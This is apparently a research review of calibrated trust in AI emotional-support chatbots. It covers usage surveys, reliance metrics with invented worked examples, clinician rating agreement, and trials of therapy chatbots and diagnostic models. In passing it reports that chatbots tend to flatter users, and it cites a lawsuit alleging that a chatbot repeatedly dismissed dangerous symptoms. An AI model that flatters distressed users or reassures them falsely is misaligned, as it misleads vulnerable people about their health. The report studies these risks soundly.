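# Calibrated trust in AI emotional support: capability statements, stated limits and feedback

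## What calibrated trust means and why emotional support is a special case

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it is high for tasks the system does well and low for tasks it does badly. The term comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Calibration now matters to many more people, because the chatbots they use for searching and office work also answer questions about panic attacks, break-ups and medication.

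Suppose an office worker has used a chatbot for a year to draft emails and repair spreadsheets. It has rarely been wrong, and she noticed when it was because the formula returned an error. One night she types that she has felt well for two months and wonders whether she can stop taking her antidepressant. The chatbot may well give her the general knowledge she needs, such as the fact that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. But the answer also depends on her dose, how long she has taken the drug and what happened the last time she stopped. A prescriber would ask about all of that and then see her again in a few weeks. Her good year with spreadsheets isn't evidence that the chatbot can advise her on this, but she can't see that from the reply, which is as fluent as the spreadsheet advice.

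### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's willingness to accept and act on what the AI says without checking it. This is close to the definition Jaidka and Cai (2026) use in *Why we believe chatbots*. Reliance is what the user does, such as skipping her next dose because the chatbot said it was safe to skip, or talking to the chatbot on an evening when she would otherwise have phoned her sister. Trustworthiness is how well the AI actually performs the task.

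People often rely on AI without fully trusting it. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. People seeking help with health or distress may rely on a chatbot they only half believe because they have nowhere else to go. In a survey by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026), 18% of Americans who had used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figure was 38%.

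Trust is also specific to a task. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, start from the philosophers' point that one can trust a person with one thing and not with another. They add that a user has good grounds for trust only if the assistant is competent and both its behaviour and the developer's interests fit her own interests. A companion app that earns more the longer a lonely customer keeps talking, for example, could be very good at conversation and still deserve little trust as a remedy for loneliness.

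Some philosophers object that "trust" is the wrong word for a machine, which has no motives or commitments and so cannot betray anyone. In their view, people only rely on it. Manzini and colleagues reply that users still experience the relationship as one of trust, and that the uncertainty that makes trust necessary between people also exists with AI. The practical problem is the same either way, because people do act on a chatbot's answers without checking them.

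### What automation research adds

Engineers encountered both kinds of error long before chatbots, and in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named them misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because it gives frequent false alarms.

Seven years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* described how trust leads to reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance, which is a behaviour, if circumstances allow. Their examples include both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned,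 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. The two match along the diagonal. Above it is over-trust, where trust exceeds capability, and below it is under-trust, which they call distrust. A designer who accepts this view tries to match users' trust to the machine's capability rather than simply raise or lower it.

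Two further properties determine how well trust matches capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or spreads over the whole system. Specificity matters a great deal for chatbots, which take every question through one text box, whereas an autopilot has separate modes. Suppose a chatbot gives sound answers to nine in ten general questions about a drug, but to only five in ten questions about whether a particular patient should stop taking it. A user who expects seven in ten sound answers to both kinds of question is about right on average, but she under-trusts the general answers and over-trusts the personal ones. A warning that lowered her expectation to five in ten for every answer would correct the second error and double the first.

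People already make some distinctions of this kind. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults and found that 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information on health, compared with 38% for advice on personal relationships. A survey of attitudes cannot show whether that gap matches a real difference in performance; that requires studies that measure reliance and accuracy together.

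Some people's trust in AI for mental health advice is probably poorly calibrated. KFF found that 62% of Americans who had used AI for this purpose trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of those who had not. Both groups are judging much the same products, so it is hard to see how both could be right. Users may trust them too much, non-users too little, or both. Suspicion is widespread, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, found that 36% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, while 17% thought the opposite.

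Trusting an AI too much or too little can do serious harm. Yarza Navarro-Schär, in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless before he reached intensive care with a pulmonary embolism. The harm from under-trust leaves no such record, because nobody files a claim when a person with no therapist and no appointment turns down help that would have worked.

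### How many people use AI this way, and which products

Estimates of how many adults use AI for emotional support range from a tenth to more than half, and much of the variation comes from how the question is worded. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked specifically about emotional support in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for it. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). KFF polled a week later and got 16%, but its question covered any information or advice about mental health, including looking up the symptoms of a condition. In the same poll, only 9% had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion.

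*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey that Elon University ran in May 2026, gives a larger figure of 27% of online US adults. It counts as "companion users" people who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes in a broad sense; 66% of them ticked entertainment and only 32% ticked discussing feelings. That 32% is about 9% of online adults, close to the figures from the other two surveys. A looser item in the same survey asked about talking through personal problems or feelings, and half the companion users agreed that they do this (Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), which would be 13 or 14% of online adults. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore one American adult in ten, or slightly more.

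The highest figure is harder to reconcile with the rest. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a December 2025 survey for George Mason University in which 53.6% of adults said they used chatbots for help with stress, anxiety or some other mental health need. Roughly 15% did so daily, a larger share than Pew found doing it at all. "Managing stress" is a broad category, and the sample had only 507 people.

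British figures need the same careful reading. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, draws on a survey of 2,028 people and treats companionship, emotional support and social interaction as one category. One in three had used AI for something in that category, nearly 10% weekly and 4% daily. eWeek reported these figures under the headline *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), although the survey had not asked about therapy. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of people who use chatbots at least weekly turn to them for personal and emotional support, a category that also includes help with important decisions. That is about a fifth of their whole sample, which came from an online panel where 93% had already tried a chatbot.

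Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is growing quickly. The Washington Times (2026) reported a RAND Corporation study in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

The products fall into three kinds. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle almost any request in text, and emotional support is one use among hundreds. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character with a personality, and customers come for the continuing relationship. Products built for therapy, such as Wysa, deliver exercises from an established treatment method and usually restrict the conversation more.

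Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of US adults have tried a companion app, though only 8% call themselves frequent users. General assistants are much more widely used. Of the companion users whom Rainie and Husser surveyed, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, 8% had used Character.AI, and 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they use most. So most people in this group never chose a mental health product or read what it was for. They were already using the chatbot for something else, as the office worker was. When asked to describe the relationship, 45% called AI just a tool and 17% called it something like a friend or confidante, compared with 29% of daily users. Because the survey captures only one point in time, it cannot show whether heavy use leads to the attachment or results from it.

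### Why emotional support is harder than route planning

A driver who follows a bad route usually finds out within an hour. She was calm when she asked for directions, she can see the road, and everyone agrees on what counts as arriving. These conditions are all weaker when someone asks for emotional support.

Jaidka and Cai note that people tend to check a chatbot's answers more when the stakes are high, as in medicine or law, but that someone who is upset, even if normally careful, tends to judge an answer by how smoothly it reads and to prefer comfort to checking. Someone who asks about an antidepressant while upset is in both situations at once. KFF's figures are consistent with this concern but do not prove it. Of people who used AI for physical health advice, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who used it for mental health followed up with a mental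 health professional. Part of that gap may reflect milder problems or the difficulty of finding a therapist.

Success is also hard to observe. If the office worker stops her tablets and feels fine for a month, that tells her little, since a relapse can take longer to appear. If she feels worse, the cause could be withdrawal, the returning illness or a bad month at work. She can't know what would have happened if she had asked a doctor instead. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew missed their error for a day, but the grounding made it obvious, and emotional support seldom produces an event so clear. Other people are unlikely to notice a mistake either. A passenger can object to a wrong turn, but most of the young people in the RAND study had told no one they were using a chatbot this way, according to The Washington Times.

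People can also feel helped by a chatbot without being helped, whereas a driver using a route planner can tell whether she has arrived. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 51% of Elon's companion users agreed that talking to AI makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and 59% that it gives them the support they need. These answers describe feelings, and feeling better may be most of what someone wants on a lonely evening. But such answers are nearly useless as evidence for a decision about medication, because a warm reply that endorses the wrong choice can feel better than a correct one that sends the person to a doctor. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the RAND researchers raise this point about their own respondents' favourable ratings, which may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter more than the quality of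 their guidance.

Experience corrects a driver's trust with almost no effort, but it corrects trust in AI emotional support much less, so developers and lawmakers have turned to five tools to supply the correction. A capability statement, which the user reads before the conversation starts, describes what the AI does well and badly and when she needs a person. A disclaimer is a fixed sentence attached to answers, such as a notice that this is not medical advice. The model generates a stated limit within a reply to fit what the user has said, for instance that it cannot judge how to stop a drug safely without knowing her history. A required reminder, given at the start or at intervals, states that she is talking to a machine. Corrective feedback gives her information over time about how things turned out, so that her trust can move towards the AI's actual performance.

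## How researchers measure whether trust fits performance

To test whether a disclaimer or a capability statement works, researchers need to know how people used the AI's advice and whether that advice was good. Most experiments establish both by having people answer each question twice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when its advice is better than one's own judgement and not otherwise. Twenty of them used this two-stage method.

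### Answering twice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) used the method in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* to test disclaimers and two other changes to a chatbot's advice. They gave 400 people hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each person answered a question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind a chatbot), and answered again. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect advice for every question and randomly chose which to show, so they knew whether following it would help.

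A participant's first answer shows what she would have done without the AI. If she picks B and changes to D after the AI recommends it, the advice influenced her. If she picks D from the start, she might have ignored the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred from such cases. Bo and colleagues therefore analysed only the disagreements, which made up 87% of their LSAT answers. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, however, use an older scoring method that uses only the advice and the final answer, so it credits a person with appropriate reliance even when she and the AI merely happened to agree.

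Each disagreement ends in one of four ways:

| | She follows the AI | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer is better | Positive LLM reliance (PL) | Negative self-reliance (NS): under-reliance |
| The AI's answer is not better | Negative LLM reliance (NL): over-reliance | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

Bo and colleagues count it as over-reliance when someone follows AI advice that is no better than their own answer. This includes switching from one wrong LSAT answer to another.

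They combine the four counts into three measures:

- Relative LLM reliance, RLR = PL / (PL + NS), is the share of good advice that people follow.
- Relative self-reliance, RSR = PS / (PS + NL), is the share of bad advice that they ignore.
- The appropriate reliance ratio, ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR), divides the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice.

An ARR of 1 means people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, as they would if they decided by coin toss. Above 1, they follow correct advice more often than wrong advice, and below 1, they follow wrong advice more often.

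All three measures require a yes or no on whether a person followed the advice, but people often follow advice only partway. Bo and colleagues faced this problem in a second task, where people guessed the number of beans in a jar and could shift their guess a little towards the AI's figure or adopt it outright. People relied on the AI in 80% of trials when any shift counted as reliance, but in only 33% when the standard was almost complete adoption. The same problem arises with advice about personal matters. If a chatbot tells the office worker that she can stop her antidepressant and she halves the dose, she has relied on it by the loose standard but not by the strict one.

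### What a notice can change: an invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people disagree with a chatbot 100 times, and that the chatbot's answer is better in 60 cases and no better in 40. One group sees a notice about the chatbot's limits, and a similar group sees no notice. A decision is right if the person follows the chatbot's answer when it is better and keeps their own when it isn't.

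| | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed (PL) | 48 | 36 |
| Good advice ignored (NS) | 12 | 24 |
| Bad advice followed (NL) | 28 | 16 |
| Bad advice ignored (PS) | 12 | 24 |
| RLR | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| ARR | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| Right decisions (PL + PS) | 60 | 60 |
| Total cost if each NL costs 3 and each NS costs 1 | 96 | 72 |

People make exactly as many right decisions with the notice as without it. The notice cuts over-reliance, or following bad advice, from 28 cases to 16, but people also follow 12 fewer pieces of good advice. ARR still rises from 1.14 to 1.5. In both groups, people would have done just as well by following the AI every time.

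ARR rises because it divides the rate of following good answers by the rate of following bad ones, and the second rate fell proportionally further. People who hardly use the advice can even score higher on a ratio of this kind. If they followed only 3 of the 60 good answers and 1 of the 40 bad ones, ARR would reach 2, although the number of right decisions would drop to 42.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide up the errors differently. They split the loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. To separate the two, they compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as they do but chooses the best occasions.

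In the invented example, people without the notice follow the AI 76 times. An ideal decision-maker who always knew which answer was better, but had to follow the AI 76 times, would take all 60 good answers and 16 bad ones. So 16 of the 40 wrong decisions come from following the AI too often, and the other 24 come from choosing badly when to follow it. With the notice, people follow the AI 52 times, so 8 wrong decisions come from following it too rarely and 32 from choosing badly when to follow it. On this measure, the notice brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal but made people worse at choosing when to rely on the AI. Judged by ARR, their choices seem to have improved. A single summary figure can mislead in either direction, so a reader also needs the four counts.

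Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Bansal and others in which people answered LSAT questions with an AI's help. Participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this explained very little of their lost performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so a notice that simply made them follow it less often could have recovered only a small part of that loss.

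A notice that reduces over-reliance can be worth having even if it produces no more right decisions, because some errors do more harm than others. Someone who ignores sound advice about sleep may lose a few nights' rest, while someone who follows bad advice about stopping a drug may relapse. If following bad advice does three times as much harm as ignoring good advice, the notice in the example reduces total harm from 96 to 72.

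That argument depends heavily on the weights, though. The notice replaces 12 cases of following bad advice with 12 of ignoring good advice, so it helps if following bad advice is the worse mistake. It does harm if ignoring good advice is worse, which may be true for a person with no therapist and nobody else to ask. At a weight of three, people who never followed the AI would do better still, with a weighted error total of 60.

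### How far the two-stage method carries over

Asking people to answer first changes the behaviour under study because, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge, it makes them think before they see the advice, which is a known way of reducing over-reliance. People who turn to a chatbot for support have usually not written down their own view beforehand, and they may be asking because they have none. Experiments of this kind could therefore understate how readily distressed people follow advice.

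Raees and Papangelis also criticise the field for testing mostly lay people and online crowd workers, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies. For emotional support, lay people are the right group to test, but these participants are calm and have little at stake beyond a small payment.

The counts also don't show why a person followed the advice. Two people may both switch to the AI's answer, one after checking its reasoning and the other after reading only the first line. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that measures based on outcomes cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. The difference would show up later, when the AI made a mistake that only the first person could catch.

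### Comparing trust ratings with accuracy

A second approach measures the gap between how much people say they trust an AI and how well it performs. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, did this with 418 British adults and an AI that classifies images of skin lesions. Each person rated 15 of the AI's predictions on sliders from 0 to 100. The researchers knew the correct diagnosis for every image, so they could compare each person's ratings with the AI's performance on the images that person had seen.

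The distance between trust and performance depends on how performance is measured. In another invented case, 10 of 100 lesions are cancerous and the AI flags 5 lesions, all of them cancers. Its accuracy, the share of all lesions it classifies correctly, is 95%. Its precision, the share of flagged lesions that are cancerous, is 100%. Its recall, the share of cancers it catches, is 50%. A user who rates her trust at 70 trusts the AI too little judged by accuracy or precision, but too much judged by recall, which matters most to someone with a melanoma. In the skin-lesion study, ratings on a general trust questionnaire came closest to recall, and case-by-case ratings came closest to accuracy. Ventura and colleagues suspect that both matches may be coincidence.

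They also found that people barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. The correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A trust slider may therefore measure little more than how accurate people think a prediction is, which at least makes it reasonable to compare trust ratings with actual accuracy.

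A user's average confidence in a chatbot's answers about a drug can match their average accuracy even if she trusts the general answers too little and the personal ones too much. To detect these errors, researchers have to compare confidence with correctness within separate groups of answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used a standard measure of this kind, expected calibration error, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Researchers sort answers into groups by how confident people were in them. If people were 90% sure of the answers in one group and 60% of those answers were correct, the gap for that group is 30 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across groups, weighted by the number of answers in each.

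Steyvers and colleagues found that people's confidence in the models' answers matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own internal confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence thus contained information about likely mistakes that users could not get from the standard explanations they read.

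### Asking people whether their trust is calibrated

The cheapest method is a questionnaire. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured "calibrated trust" with five statements that college students rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements covered confidence in the chatbot as a limited support tool and awareness of its limitations. The students had read a description of a chatbot but had not used one.

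A scale like this cannot show that trust matches performance, because it measures trust but not performance. Two students could give identical answers, one thinking of a chatbot that handles panic attacks well and the other of a chatbot that handles them badly. They would get the same score, although at most one of them could be right about her chatbot. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues had no chatbot, so there was no performance to compare with the answers.

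People can also score higher on the scale by repeating what they have just read. Students whose description included a warning that the chatbot could not replace professional care then rated statements about its limitations. Agreeing with these statements shows that they noticed the warning, but a person can know that a chatbot is no substitute for a doctor and still act on its advice about her medication. A promise to protect users' data, which contains no information about the quality of the advice, raised scores slightly more than the warning did. That is hard to explain if the scale measures calibration, but would be expected if it partly measures goodwill towards the product.

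Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, found a similar pattern among 342 AI users in South Korea. Those who trusted their system more also rated their trust as better calibrated (a correlation of 0.63), and those who rated it as better calibrated reported relying on the system more (0.60). More trust does not always mean better calibration, since a person who completely trusts an unreliable system is badly calibrated. Rehman states that the scale measures people's belief that their trust is well placed. One of its three items, "I rely on the system appropriately", mentions reliance, which probably inflates the correlation between calibration ratings and reliance. Because the survey did not record which system each person had in mind, researchers cannot check the answers against performance.

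### When experts disagree on the right answer

Every measure that compares trust or reliance with performance needs a way to tell which answers are correct. The LSAT has an answer key, and a biopsy can provide the diagnosis for a skin lesion. But clinicians often disagree about the right reply to a message from someone in distress.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. After training together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when differences in scores have almost nothing to do with differences between the replies. Agreement on the eight qualities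 ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values under 0.40 are conventionally considered poor.

Raters disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. The lowest agreement score, 0.087, was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly the reply conveyed the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for this because they wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI rather than a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. So even experts who agree that an AI should make its limits clear may disagree about whether a particular reply has done so.

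This can change the measures even when people's behaviour stays the same. In the invented example, people who saw the notice followed 36 pieces of good advice and 16 pieces of bad advice. Suppose a second clinician judges 10 of those 36 replies to be bad. Both counts are now 26, the 100 cases split into 50 good and 50 bad, and ARR drops from 1.5 to 1, the value a coin toss would give.

A panel of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, is small, and other researchers have found much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians judged how chatbots responded to users at risk of suicide, using a detailed rubric with categories that included "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm". Their agreement was about 0.77. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety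 Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also reports substantial agreement among raters applying criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters were not specialists, but clinicians had helped to write the criteria.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that people agree more easily on whether a reply breaks a specific rule, such as not describing methods of suicide, than on how empathetic or helpful it is. Researchers can therefore test whether users reject plainly dangerous replies. They can also test users' trust in answers to factual questions, such as whether stopping a drug suddenly causes withdrawal symptoms. But whether a lonely person should have followed a chatbot's advice to phone her brother is a matter of opinion. Agreement among raters also doesn't prove them right, since they may share a mistake.

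### Later outcomes as a substitute

If nobody can grade the advice, researchers can look at what happens to the people who receive it. Jafari and colleagues argue that the quality that matters only becomes clear later, in whether a person seeks help, stays in treatment and improves. One of their psychiatrists gave the example of telling someone she is doing fine, which may feel supportive at the time but delay treatment for years.

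Later symptoms or well-being are the most direct outcome to measure, but they are slow to appear, and researchers lose track of participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 of them (37%) took part in a second survey about a year later. If people who had become much worse or much better were less likely to return, the results would be skewed. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but any such correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out. Even a complete follow-up would not isolate the chatbot's effect, because people's jobs, relationships and medication can also change over a year.

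Help-seeking is quicker to observe. A researcher can record whether someone opens a link to a counselling service or books an appointment, although Zhang and colleagues asked only whether students intended to seek help, and people often don't act on their intentions. The right amount of help-seeking is also unclear. KFF's figure for people who followed up with a professional after using AI for mental health advice doesn't show how many of them needed to. Someone with ordinary exam nerves may be right not to seek help. Deciding who should have sought it requires a clinical judgement about each person, so researchers again lack a set of correct answers to compare behaviour against.

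Researchers measure dependence, meaning that a person needs the chatbot or uses it in place of other people, because no single reply reveals this harm. Hours of use are easy to log but hard to interpret. Two hours a night may mean that a chatbot is replacing time with friends, or that a housebound person has found some company. Growing willingness to take advice is just as ambiguous. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people's uptake of a chatbot's advice rose over repeated sessions, as did their ratings of its usefulness. Both trends could occur because users were learning that the advice was good or because they were becoming less critical.

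Researchers can test whether a notice affects users' outcomes without grading the chatbot's replies. They show the notice to a randomly chosen half of a product's users. If the two halves later differ in symptoms or visits to a doctor, the notice is probably the cause, provided that similar people drop out of each half. But the trial cannot show why the halves differ. Users who saw the notice might do better because they learned when to believe the chatbot, or because the notice put them off using it at all.

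## Where AI support is reliable and where a person is needed

A truthful capability statement has to describe each task separately, because a chatbot that explains panic attacks well may answer medication questions badly. Developers writing one need to know how well the AI performs each task, with which users and compared with what. Randomised trials now provide some of this evidence for coping skills. There is much less evidence on mania, so the wording there has to depend more on how much harm a mistake would do.

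### Listening, explaining and practising coping skills

Raters comparing single replies to someone in distress tend to judge AI favourably against people on empathy and compassion, according to the research reviewed in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026). *MentalHospital* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated psychiatric consultations with 12 LLMs, 8 experts and 14 trainees. The best LLMs scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, and the experts scored 1.22. But the experts interviewed better (4.25 against 3.72) because they gathered clinical information more efficiently. On objective measures of competence, trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and experts beat it by 37.

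A user who wants to put a bad evening into words mostly needs empathy, but one who wants to know whether her sleeplessness is a symptom of something needs a good interviewer.

The developer's instructions also affect how well a chatbot listens. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) describes a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women. One group talked to GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic, non-judgemental and sensitive to trauma, another talked to GPT-4 without them, and a third was put on a waiting list. The researchers concluded that the instructions, not just the model, played a critical part in the benefit. If so, good results for one product may not apply to another that runs on the same model.

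Chatbots are probably most dependable when explaining a condition. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) rates LLMs' medical knowledge highly but argues that they are not yet safe to make clinical decisions alone. It criticizes them for working from what a patient has written without accounting for what is missing.

Practising coping skills has the best trial evidence. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' symptoms improved significantly, and that users said they could trust it about as much as a mental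 health professional. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it receive no attention and have no reason to expect to feel better. The trial suggests that Therabot is better than waiting, but it cannot show that Therabot is as good as a therapist or better than an ordinary chatbot.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app with an ordinary chatbot. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, an app that delivers a brief therapy focused on finding solutions, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither. Both chatbot groups improved more than the third group on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The average chatbot user therefore improved more than about two thirds of the people who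 used neither.

These results support only a modest claim. Neither chatbot significantly reduced anxiety, improved well-being or lowered scores on a second depression scale. Only 39% of the ChatMind group and 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, but the trial was designed to detect only very large effects, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

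Older and simpler chatbots have produced similar results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Depression fell in the short term across the studies, but results for anxiety were mixed. In one trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than students who only received information.

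Some of the evidence companies can cite is weaker than this. Van Swearingen and Hull (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, measured changes among users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer. They had no comparison group, so the users might have changed without the chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an app called Flourish, but its researchers acknowledge that some of the benefit may have come from simply taking part and feeling supported.

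None of this shows that a chatbot can provide long-term therapy. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. The gains may last, but most of those trials reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks.

Trial results may also depend on whether people wanted a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They concluded that AI support was better only for people who chose it, but that it shifted preferences even among those who hadn't chosen it. An employer or insurer that steers people towards a chatbot therefore shouldn't expect the results that volunteers get.

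### Why a model's own score misleads its users

Most medical tests of AI models give the model a clearly written case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 participants, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how members of the public did when they used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ themselves. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) recount the results in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. Alone, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, these participants did no better than a control group without AI.

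Suppose a banner above the chat box read "Identifies the right condition in 95% of cases". That would be accurate for a model given a complete description of the case, but a user would naturally take it as her own chance of getting the right answer. In this trial, that chance was about one in three, so if she believed the banner, her trust would be some 60 percentage points too high. She needs to know how often people like her reach the right answer with the chatbot and how often they do without it.

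Accuracy can drop at any point in the conversation. A user may leave out a symptom that seems irrelevant, the model may not ask about it, or the user may pick the wrong condition from several the model suggests. Giving the models more medical knowledge would hardly help, since they already identified the condition in about 19 of 20 cases when they had the full description.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones might be better at asking questions. Hua and colleagues examined this in July 2026 with models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their study did not repeat the Oxford trial, because the patients were scripted, but it did test the model's side of the conversation. Physicians wrote four cases that open with a vague message and reveal the danger later. In one, a patient who is vomiting suspects food poisoning, but she has diabetes and has skipped her insulin,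 which can be an emergency.

In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. The researchers then added a short instruction to ask about urgency first. With it, the number of conversations that opened with home-care advice fell from 9 to 0, but still only one model began by asking the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Developers could therefore fix part of the problem without waiting for a better model. Four cases, each run once per model, are too few to estimate how often such failures happen in real use.

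The instruction also helped with preparing for an appointment. It required a short summary that the patient could read to a clinician, and 10 of 12 conversations then included one, up from none. The researchers checked only whether a summary was present, so its quality is uncertain. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks as they used LLMs around clinic visits. Such a study can show how people use the tools but not whether their appointments go better. Still, the risk is low, because a clinician can ask about anything a poor summary leaves out.

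### Diagnosis when the system asks the questions

AI can diagnose very well when it gathers the information itself. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company's researchers described in *Science* in October 2026, simulates a panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

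The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 simulated cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published because they were hard. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

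Specialists, who would normally treat many of the hardest cases, did not take part, and each physician worked alone. A simulation also can't show whether patients would recover sooner. Even so, the margin is large, and other work supports the result. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. It is no longer true that AI "cannot diagnose".

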